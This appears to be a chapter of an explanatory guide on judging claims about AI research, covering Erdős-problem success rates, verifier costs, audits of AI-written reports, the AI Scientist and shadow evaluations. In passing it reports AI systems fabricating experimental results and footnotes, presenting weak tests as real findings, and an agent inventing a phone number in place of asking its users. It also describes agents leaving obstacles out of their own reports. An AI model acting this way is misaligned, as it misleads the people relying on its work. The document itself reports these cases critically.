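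Attempts multiply across teams, tasks and runs. Suppose ten teams each try 20 tasks, with five runs per task, and each run has a 0.3% chance of success. Any one team has about a 26% chance of at least one success, but the chance that at least one of the ten teams succeeds is about 95%. If a reader asks the successful team how many runs it made, the team can truthfully say 100. But the reader heard of a success because all the teams together made 1,000 runs, a total that nobody has counted.

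The formula needs care when the attempts are not independent. Suppose a system solves half the problems in some field 4% of the time and can never solve the other half, for an average of 2%. One run on each of 100 randomly chosen problems yields at least one success 87% of the time, as before. A hundred runs on a single randomly chosen problem yield a success only about 49% of the time, because there is a 50% chance that the system can never solve that problem. Spreading the runs over many problems is therefore more likely to produce a success to publicize. This makes selection among tasks especially important in mathematics, which has thousands of open problems.

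### The cost of recognising a success

The formula also assumes that a verifier, either a person or a program, picks out the successful attempt. If the verifier approves only half the correct answers, the 2% system's rate of recognised success drops to 1% per try, and its chance of at least one recognised success in 100 tries falls from 87% to 63%.

Wrong approvals are usually the larger expense. Suppose the verifier approves every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. A hundred attempts with a 2% success rate would produce about two correct answers and ten wrong ones that it approves, and an expert has to read all twelve. If a run costs $10 and a careful reading costs $500, the runs cost $1,000 and the reading about $6,000, so an announcement that gives only the computing cost omits most of the total cost.

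Lean removes much of the reading, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended problem and whether the result is new, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Terence Tao, points out. They may also have to check that the readable proof matches the formal one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the theorem is not in much doubt, but Lean did not check the argument that mathematicians will read in the paper.

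### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

One study reports nearly everything a reader needs for this kind of accounting. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that lists each one as open or solved. In December 2025, researchers led by Google DeepMind gave 700 of the open ones to Aletheia, the agent with its own built-in verifier. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published the failures along with the successes:

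| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that Aletheia returned | 212 |
| Candidates that experts could grade | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered the question as written but not as intended. Erdős sometimes worded problems loosely, and loose wording can allow a trivial case that settles the problem in a few lines. A proof checker would also have accepted these solutions if someone had formalised the loose wording. The remaining 12 candidates were for problems too ambiguous to grade.

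Aletheia's verifier had approved all these candidates, but more than two thirds of the gradable ones were wrong, compared with under a fifth on the PhD-level exercises. The verifier could have been just as accurate on both sets, because when correct solutions are rare, even a small rate of wrong approvals is enough for wrong answers to outnumber them. The verifier may also have rejected correct solutions to some of the 488 problems for which Aletheia returned nothing, so the model may have produced more correct solutions than the 13 that people recognised.

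The same run supports several success rates:

| Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 13 of 200, or 6.5% | How often does a candidate that Aletheia offers answer the intended question? |
| 13 of 700, or 1.9% | How often does Aletheia correctly settle a problem from the list, by any route? |
| 4 of 700, or 0.6% | How often does it find a solution that nobody is known to have found before? |

Someone deciding whether to check Aletheia's output needs the 6.5% figure, which means reading about 15 candidates to find each useful one. Bloom, who wants an accurate database, would care more about the 1.9%, since an old solution serves him as well as a new one. The 0.6% is the closest to a rate of original research, but it rests on only four successes. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.5%. An enthusiast could also truthfully say that 31.5% of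 the graded solutions were technically correct.

The count of four new solutions has itself been revised. On 5 February 2026, a week after first posting the study, Feng and colleagues lowered the count from six to five by reclassifying Aletheia's solution to problem 935 as an independent rediscovery. By August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described the study's results as four new solutions and nine old ones. Counts like this one tend to shrink as people keep searching for earlier solutions, so a new count deserves less trust than one that has stood for a year.

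Human experts identified the rediscoveries. They first checked whether a proof was correct, then searched for earlier versions. The search was difficult because the same result may appear under another name or as a side remark in a paper on something else. Feng and colleagues found that this expert checking was the bottleneck, rather than generating the proofs. They also warn that unnoticed recall of training data can amount to "subconscious plagiarism".

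The team published its failures on Tao's advice. If it had announced only the 13 successes, the study would have looked like a list of solved problems, and other teams would not have known to expect about ten wrong proofs for every proof worth keeping. Reporting the 137 wrong answers also makes the successes more credible, because the team evidently did not choose which results to show.

### What "open for decades" measures

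In October 2025, two months before the Aletheia run, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems that had been "open for decades". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called this a dramatic misinterpretation. On his site, "open" means that he personally does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful, but it had not proved anything new. Weil deleted the post.

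The mistake was easy to repeat. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price gave batches of Erdős problems to AI models that December. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem that no person had already solved. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős himself had solved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

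A problem may stay open for fifty years because strong mathematicians keep failing to solve it, or because nobody has tried since it appeared in an obscure paper. The phrase "open for decades" suggests the first reason, but it also leaves out a denominator, the number of people who tried. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia settled had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, raised the same worry in *FrontierMath*, asking how hard people had previously tried to solve the Erdős problems that AI was solving. Its own set of open problems includes only ones that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

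Obscurity does not explain every case. The unit distance problem was among the best known that Erdős posed. It concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to his conjecture using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

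Claims about how long a famous problem has been open can also mislead. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten further results and said at first that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts who read the proofs found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The model still deserves credit for finishing the proofs, but other mathematicians had recently brought those two problems closer to a solution, so the problems' age overstated how much work was left for the model.

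### Tao's caveats and the trade-off he saw

Tao, who worked closely with the community around Bloom's website, was careful about what AI solutions to Erdős problems showed. In January 2026, he wrote about problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide one another. Price and Barreto had found a solution with GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao called it a milestone and a sign of a genuine increase in capability, but with several qualifications:

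- AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt.
- The solution was in the spirit of the problem, as the website's community had reconstructed it.
- Nobody had found the same result in the literature, to the best of the community's knowledge.
- People had found similar results with similar proofs.
- In most earlier cases, a solution had later turned up in the literature.

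A reader could use these qualifications as a checklist for any claim that a result is the first of its kind. They cover human help, the intended meaning, and how new the result is. The word "knowledge" allows for the possibility that someone will later find an older proof.

A few days later, Tao described a pattern across the solutions known by then. The more of the work AI had done, the easier or less novel the result tended to be:

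| What AI contributed | What the result was like |
|---|---|
| The whole solution | Short, mostly following a standard technique, and often close to a published result |
| A modification of an existing solution | A partial solution made complete, or a proof with better numerical values |
| Crucial calculations or key steps, in a long exchange with people | Moderately complicated and novel |
| Secondary work such as code, references or pictures | A difficult research paper, written mostly by traditional means |

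Selection alone could produce part of this pattern. People announce a result if it is difficult or if AI found it without help, so they seldom mention an easy problem that a person solved with a little AI assistance. Leaving out those cases makes difficulty and autonomy look more opposed than they are. But selection cannot explain why difficult, fully autonomous solutions were missing, since those would have drawn the most attention. Their absence in January 2026 was good evidence that AI could not yet produce them, or could do so only very rarely.

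Scientific American reported in early 2026, based on a page Tao started, that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search. For comparison, 111 problems changed status in the 20 months before September 2025, some of them also because someone had found an old proof.

These figures are now out of date. Within about four months, the unit distance result became an exception to the trade-off, because it was both difficult and the work of a model. Also in May 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem tried, each solution cost nearly $12,000. By August, Bloom's database held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

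The difference between the 2.5% and Aletheia's 0.6% doesn't mean that AI had become four times as good, because the lists of problems were different. The later team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, which may favour precise and well-understood questions. But by then people had been working through the database with AI for months and had removed many of the easiest problems, so the rest were probably harder on average.

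AI makes it easy for Price to produce proofs, but other people have to verify them. He would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh chat check it, and repeat this until the proof seemed to hold. Quanta Magazine reports that he says he cannot verify the final results himself, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who will. Others are less careful. Bloom complains that people post 100- to 200-page papers that AI wrote and checked and that no human has read. These attempts are visible, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows which ones succeeded.

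### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI did not always say in its 2026 announcements how many problems a model had attempted. When it published the unit distance result in May, it said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*), which could mean ten problems or a thousand. The number does not matter if the claim is only that AI can make an important mathematical discovery. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof".

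Not knowing the total number of attempts matters more when judging costs. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That figure excludes the cost of any problems the model failed to solve and the work of the people who helped turn the arguments into manuscripts.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They were grouped into 372 families, each concerning one problem that the model had solved or made progress on, out of about 4,000 it had been given. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Most came from a single prompt. *New Math from OpenAI*,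 by thezvi, quotes a line from that prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it is "open". Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer.

The denominator of 4,000 rules out the sceptical explanation that OpenAI tried a huge number of problems and published a few flukes. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each problem would be expected to solve about four of the 4,000, but OpenAI's published results cover 372. A single success would have been weak evidence, because such a model would get at least one 98% of the time. The evidence is still substantial if only computer-checked proofs count. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* counted 127 solved problems with Lean proofs at the time of release, or 3.2% of the 4,000. The share of main results with such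 proofs later rose to about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which is only a rough success rate. It is inflated by problems on which the model made progress without solving them. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that the manuscripts contain only results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the figure may leave out other problems the model solved.

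An average is also a poor guide to any particular problem, and OpenAI has not published a list of the problems the model failed to solve. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 were of a kind the model solves 90% of the time, and that it solved only 12 of the other 3,600. That would produce 372 successes. A mathematician with a new problem would then have either a 90% chance or a 0.3% chance, and she couldn't tell which from the published total. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, and says this is how open science works.

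It is also unclear how OpenAI chose the 4,000. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that they suspect the model posed some problems itself, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If a model picks its own questions, it may pick ones it can answer. Its results would be just as true, but its success rate would be a poor guide to how well it answers other people's questions.

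The number of attempts per problem also matters. If the model had five tries at each problem, a success rate of only 1.9% per try would be enough to produce a total of 9.3%. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises people to treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. It also reports that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted, had urged AI companies to disclose both. OpenAI's account may well be accurate, but readers cannot confirm it from the proofs, since a proof from the fifth try looks the same as one from the first.

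Some of the most famous results did not come from the fixed procedure. One is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain strip. Another concerns a case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The low average cost and the single prompt therefore may not apply to the results that attracted the most attention.

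The figure of three hours per result also covers only successes. If the model also spent about three hours on each problem it failed to solve, the total was around 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family. Mathematicians also have to read the papers, many of which are over 100 pages long.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Those three are 0.4% of the 722, which is a minimum because it includes only papers in which someone found a fatal error within a day. OpenAI later corrected others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, with the risk concentrated in those without a Lean proof. Because the papers depend on one another, one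 error can affect several of them, so a count of withdrawn papers may exaggerate how many separate mistakes the model made.

Comparing OpenAI's 9.3% with Aletheia's 1.9% does not measure progress, because the problems were different and OpenAI reported only what it chose to publish. Rerunning the newer model on Aletheia's 700 problems would not help much, because many of the solutions are now public and may be in its training data. Epoch AI and Bloom have built a benchmark from Erdős problems, and they avoid selection among tasks by fixing the list in advance and publishing it with the evaluation software. But the benchmark requires proofs in Lean, which distorts scores in a different way, because a system that found a proof but could not formalise it would score the same as one that found nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the model's unit distance proof took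 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

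## Judging papers, reviews and reports written with AI

In September 2020, the Guardian published an opinion essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article". The robot was GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The Next Web (2020) objected that people had done more of the work than the headline suggested. The newspaper's staff had given GPT-3 guidelines and a detailed introduction, had it write eight essays, and then edited the best parts of each into one. The staff said they could have run any of the essays whole. But they did not publish the originals in full or list their edits, so readers couldn't tell how much of the published essay's coherence came from GPT-3.

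An editor who splices drafts together has far more influence on the result than one who picks a favourite. Choosing one essay out of eight supplies 3 bits of information. An editor who builds an essay from ten passages, taking each from any of the eight drafts, is choosing among 8¹⁰ possible essays, or about a billion, which can supply 30 bits.

AI-written research raises the same question of credit, and it is harder to check than software. A compiler comes with tests, and its mistakes tend to show up when someone runs it, but a literature review can't be run, and a false sentence in one looks just like a true one. Good prose used to be some evidence that a writer understood the subject, but language models write fluently whether or not the content is sound. The first draft of Schwartz's physics paper, for example, was polished but faulty.

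Descriptions of experiments can mislead in the same way. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open scientific problems, cites MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which AI agents wrote machine-learning papers. The benchmark's developers found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents, but someone who read only the papers could easily have thought them sound.

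People may also have contributed the most valuable part of the work before the model started writing. Someone who asks a model why a drug helps men but not women has already noticed the interesting fact, and the finished review won't show who noticed it. People can choose the sources and framing too. Letting the agent pick its own question removes some of this human contribution, but *Into the Unknown* points out that a weak paper may then reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both.

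### Auditing a research synthesis

A research synthesis, such as a literature review or a market report, draws conclusions from many sources. A reader can audit one by checking a random sample of its claims against the sources it cites, looking for studies it left out, and comparing it with an expert's work on the same question.

A reader can estimate the error rate only by checking a random sample of the claims. Checking the claims that look suspicious finds more errors per hour but doesn't show how common errors are. The few claims that the main conclusion depends on are worth checking separately, because the conclusion could be wrong even if only 5% of all the claims are.

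For each claim, the checker has to decide whether the cited source supports it and whether it is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, keeps these judgments apart. Its rules lead to verdicts like these:

| What the checker finds | Does the citation support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source backs all of it | Yes | Yes, unless other evidence conflicts |
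| The cited source backs only one part | Partly | It depends on the evidence for the rest |
| The cited source doesn't cover it, but another source backs it | No | Yes |
| The cited page won't load | Unknown | Unknown, unless another source settles it |

A true claim with an irrelevant citation is a small problem for someone who only wants the facts, but it matters more to someone judging the AI, because the system may have recalled the fact from its training data and added the source afterwards. *CompareDR* also warns against counting a difference in conditions as a contradiction. For example, two trials of a drug at different doses can have different results without either being wrong.

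Checking a review's claims doesn't reveal what it left out. A review can describe ten successful trials accurately and still mislead its readers by omitting five failures, so *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats factual accuracy and coverage as complementary questions. One way to measure coverage is to have an expert search independently. If the expert finds 40 relevant studies and the AI finds 50, with 30 on both lists, the AI found 75% of the expert's studies. If the two searches were independent, the AI also found about 75% of all the relevant studies, which puts the total at about 67. The two lists contain 60 different studies, so both searches missed about seven. The real number missed is usually higher, because both searches tend to find the famous studies and miss the obscure ones.

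For the comparison, an expert should write on the same question as the AI, with the same deadline and access to sources. Judges who wrote neither version then read both without knowing which one the AI wrote. The two should have the same format and similar lengths, because a longer report can look more thorough. Blinding keeps the judges' opinions about AI from affecting the verdict, but they may still prefer confident prose, so they should also see the results of the claim checks.

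An audit covers only the version the auditor read. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that AI research agents are unreliable when they revise a report over several turns. If the AI rewrites a report to fix errors an auditor found, the auditor needs to check a new sample of passages, including some that were correct before.

### How accurate Kosmos was, statement by statement

Kosmos is a research system built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. Over as long as 12 hours, its agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel, and it then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a publication or a piece of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or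 papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses or searched the literature themselves, so the results measure whether the statements were true, not whether the citations backed them. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Number | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which interprets the two together | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
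| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The scientists rejected 21 of the 102 statements, an error rate of 20.6%. Another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n*, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.206 and *n* = 102, the interval runs from about 14% to 29%. For the synthesis statements alone, where 8 of 19 were wrong, it runs from 23% to 64%.

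These intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the 102 statements as independent, but they came from only three reports. One bad assumption early in a report can make many later statements wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of statements per report and *ρ* measures how alike statements in the same report are. With *m* at 34, even a *ρ* as low as 0.05 would leave the equivalent of about 38 independent statements and widen the overall interval to between 11% and 36%. No formula can correct for the choice of the three reports, which Mitchener and colleagues describe as representative.

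The overall accuracy of 79% also overstates the accuracy of the synthesis, which is the part of a report that most people read it for. Synthesis statements made up 19% of the sample but 38% of the errors. If errors were independent, a conclusion that requires five statements to be true, each with a 79.4% chance, would hold only about 32% of the time.

Mitchener and colleagues also report that collaborating scientists judged a full run equivalent to about six months of research. They separately estimated 4.1 months by counting 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers read (375 hours) and two hours for each of 166 data analyses (332 hours). But this second estimate measures effort, and it would be the same if the reading had produced nothing useful.

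A test on unpublished work is better evidence. Scientists gave Kosmos the data from a study, unpublished at the time, of how cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos reached the same explanation as the original researchers, that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 molecules it ranked highest matched theirs. People had chosen the data and asked a question they knew had an interesting answer, so the test shows skill at analysis more than skill at finding problems. The result is also one of seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues chose to highlight, so we can't infer a success rate from it.

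### Citations in deep-research reports

AI companies sell "deep research" agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from two sets of 100 tasks. On DRBench, a set of PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, whose tasks come from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks and scoring differed, so the lower DRACO scores don't show that agents got worse. The DRBench figures also rest on the assumption that an evaluator can open the cited pages, which has to be checked separately because some citations lead to pages that don't exist.

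Dead links are the easiest fault to notice, but they may not be the most common. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Every company's models scored lowest on factual accuracy. When the agents searched more, accuracy fell further, while the share of working, relevant links stayed about the same. Readers therefore learn very little about whether a report is right by checking that a few of its links open and are on topic.

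Language models often do the checking in these benchmarks, and their mistakes can distort the results. If 10% of a report's citations are bad, and the checking model flags 10% of the good ones while missing 20% of the bad ones, the measured error rate will be 17%. By rechecking a random subset, people can estimate this distortion and correct the measured rate without reading every source.

### How people chose the AI Scientist's papers

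The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automates machine-learning research from first idea to finished manuscript. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

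People did not edit the text, code or figures, but they made several choices:

1. They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it proposed about 20 ideas.
2. They changed the prompt to ask for practical applications, and it proposed about 20 more.
3. They picked three ideas out of the 40.
4. They had the system carry out each idea several times, then submitted the best manuscript for each.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, say that people checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. They argue that this filtering only saved money, because without it the same papers would have existed among many others.

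That is a good defence of the claim that the system can produce a paper of this standard, and Yamada and colleagues say they were aiming for at least one success, not a success rate. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the system can do research without people, because people checked that the code does what the paper describes, and an unsupervised agent would need to get that right itself. With no filtering and, say, five attempts at each of the 40 ideas, the system would have sent 200 manuscripts to a workshop that received 43 submissions in all.

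The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has a 70% chance, at least one gets in 97% of the time. If each has only a 20% chance, at least one still gets in 49% of the time. So papers much worse than the average submission could still get one acceptance out of three. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

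Yamada and colleagues also found faults in the accepted paper. It tested whether a neural network would handle new combinations of familiar parts better if its training discouraged sudden changes in how it represented successive inputs, and it reported that this did not help. They examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A network can answer repeated questions from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how it handles new ones, and the negative result may not be reliable. The paper also misinterpreted one graph and drew a conclusion that another graph contradicted. They report that the workshop reviewers mainly asked for a better justification of the method and for tests on other networks and tasks.

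### What an acceptance is worth

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's argument is convincing and interesting enough for a particular venue, but they seldom rerun its experiments. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, it sent some papers to two separate committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

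In the 2021 experiment, whose figures Lu and colleagues reproduce, one committee accepted 48% of the papers that the other accepted and 17% of those that the other rejected. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a second committee would also accept the paper by 0.48 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.8. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, that raises the chance from 25% to about 48%. One acceptance is real evidence of quality, but much weaker evidence than people tend to assume when they hear that an AI's paper passed peer review.

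Acceptance is even weaker evidence of reliability or autonomy. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Reviewers also cannot see who did the work. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in 2025 at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

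AI reviewers could make checking papers less work for humans. Lu and colleagues built one that matched the balanced accuracy of human reviewers, about 66%, on papers published after its training data ended. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so it can hide which kind of error a reviewer makes. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, about three times the human rate, but it rejected fewer of the papers that the conference had accepted. Its acceptance of a paper multiplies the odds that the conference accepted it by only about 1.6. Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models. That may well be true, but part of the rise in scores could come from more persuasive writing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which AI reviewers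 overrated AI-written papers, rewarded confident overclaiming and marked down papers that disclosed risks.

### What authors disclosed at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI to be the first author of every paper and asked people to disclose their own part. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three AI models reviewed each complete paper, human experts read the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

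Authors rated the split between human and AI work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. Papers in the top category at every stage, meaning AI did at least 95% of the work, made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. This implies that the conference accepted about 12% of the fully AI-driven papers and 21% of the others. A gap at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that human involvement improved the papers. People also contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental designs than to the analysis and writing, which fits the worry that AI may write most of a paper whose research question came largely from people.

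The ratings are self-reported, and authors at a conference for AI-led research had a reason to overstate the AI's share. "95% of the work" is also ambiguous. If a person spends ten minutes suggesting the central idea and an AI spends ten hours testing it, the AI has done 98% of the work by time, but few scientists would divide the credit that way. Even so, these disclosures are more useful than the one-line acknowledgement in many papers, because they show which stage a person worked on.

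An automated check of the references, which did not rely on authors' own accounts, found a match for every reference in about 44% of submissions and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in each of the rest. Some flagged references may be real works that the search missed. The AI reviewers also disagreed with one another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 out of 6, while GPT-5 gave 2.30 and came closer to the human experts. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

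### Experts who had already done the work

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a stricter test than blind review, so they designed what they call a shadow evaluation. They asked researchers with unpublished papers to give an agent their own research questions and grade its answers. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. They ran the evaluation on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each paper, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments.

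The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the results as real findings. Both projects finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in nearly all the same ways, so the scaffold is a less likely explanation.

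The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the experts later found. AI review is therefore not always lenient. The agents needed to change the research in response, but they mostly added caveats.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own methods. The team also acknowledges in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some members are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed and published most of the material. Such bias could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but it is less likely to explain scores this low. Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since the test.

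Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a similar test with everyday work. Anson Ho, a researcher there, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks that people at Epoch AI had already done. In one, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written himself, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho gave it the topic, the survey questions, the results, and earlier articles as a guide to style.

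Claude's first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. It also gave an explanation, without evidence, for why forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds. The revised draft fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho concluded that starting from scratch would be better. In another task, Claude Code built a working copy of the web page for an economic model, but the copy's predictions were far from the original's. In the last task, ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes. In each case, a reader who only looked quickly would have missed the worst faults.

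Ho was the only judge, knew which version was the AI's and had written the original article. The standard was whether Ho would use the result. That is a reasonable test of whether AI can replace Ho's work, but not of whether a more patient user could get a good article from Claude. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from 17 November 2026 that tested six newer models on real tasks there. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

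### An AI's account of its own work

Some reports about what AI can do are themselves written by AI. A reader can audit such a report like any other synthesis, and the result is direct evidence about the system that produced it. A statement about how the report was made, such as "the system chose every source without help", is testimony that the rest of the text can't confirm. Checking it takes a log of the run, or at least an interaction card that sets out the main prompts and replies. If the report concludes that AI writes reliable reports, its AI authorship supports that conclusion only if the report passes the audit.

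People's accounts are testimony too, but they can be specific enough to be useful. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), an article about how agents are changing science, describes AI's part in writing it. Its authors drafted the text themselves, revised it partly in dialogue with a language model and used agents to search the literature. They used the agents' summaries and quotations to decide what to read, then read every work they cited. They admit that the agents sometimes got names wrong or judged an article one-sidedly. Reading the cited works would expose such errors about those works, but not about an article they had skipped because of a bad summary.

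A model's account of its own work can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent writing a literature review can't open a dozen papers and summarises them from their abstracts without saying so. Readers would assume it had read them in full.

Such omissions make a clean report weaker evidence that the work went smoothly. If agents meet a serious obstacle in 30% of runs and mention it 80% of the time, then when a report mentions none, there is still about an 8% chance that the agent met one. If they mention it only half the time, the chance rises to about 18%. These rates are illustrative, but an auditor could estimate the real ones by removing files on purpose and counting how often the agent reports the loss.

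Logs can reveal what the agent's summary leaves out. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, it needed a phone number for Apple's review process and made one up instead of asking them. Apple still approved the app, so the result gave no sign that the number was made up. But the shadow-evaluation team spent over a hundred hours reading its logs, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Nobody can read that much, so auditors have to search or sample the logs, and they may still miss an obstacle that the agent never mentioned.

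## Recording and running projects so that they can serve as evidence

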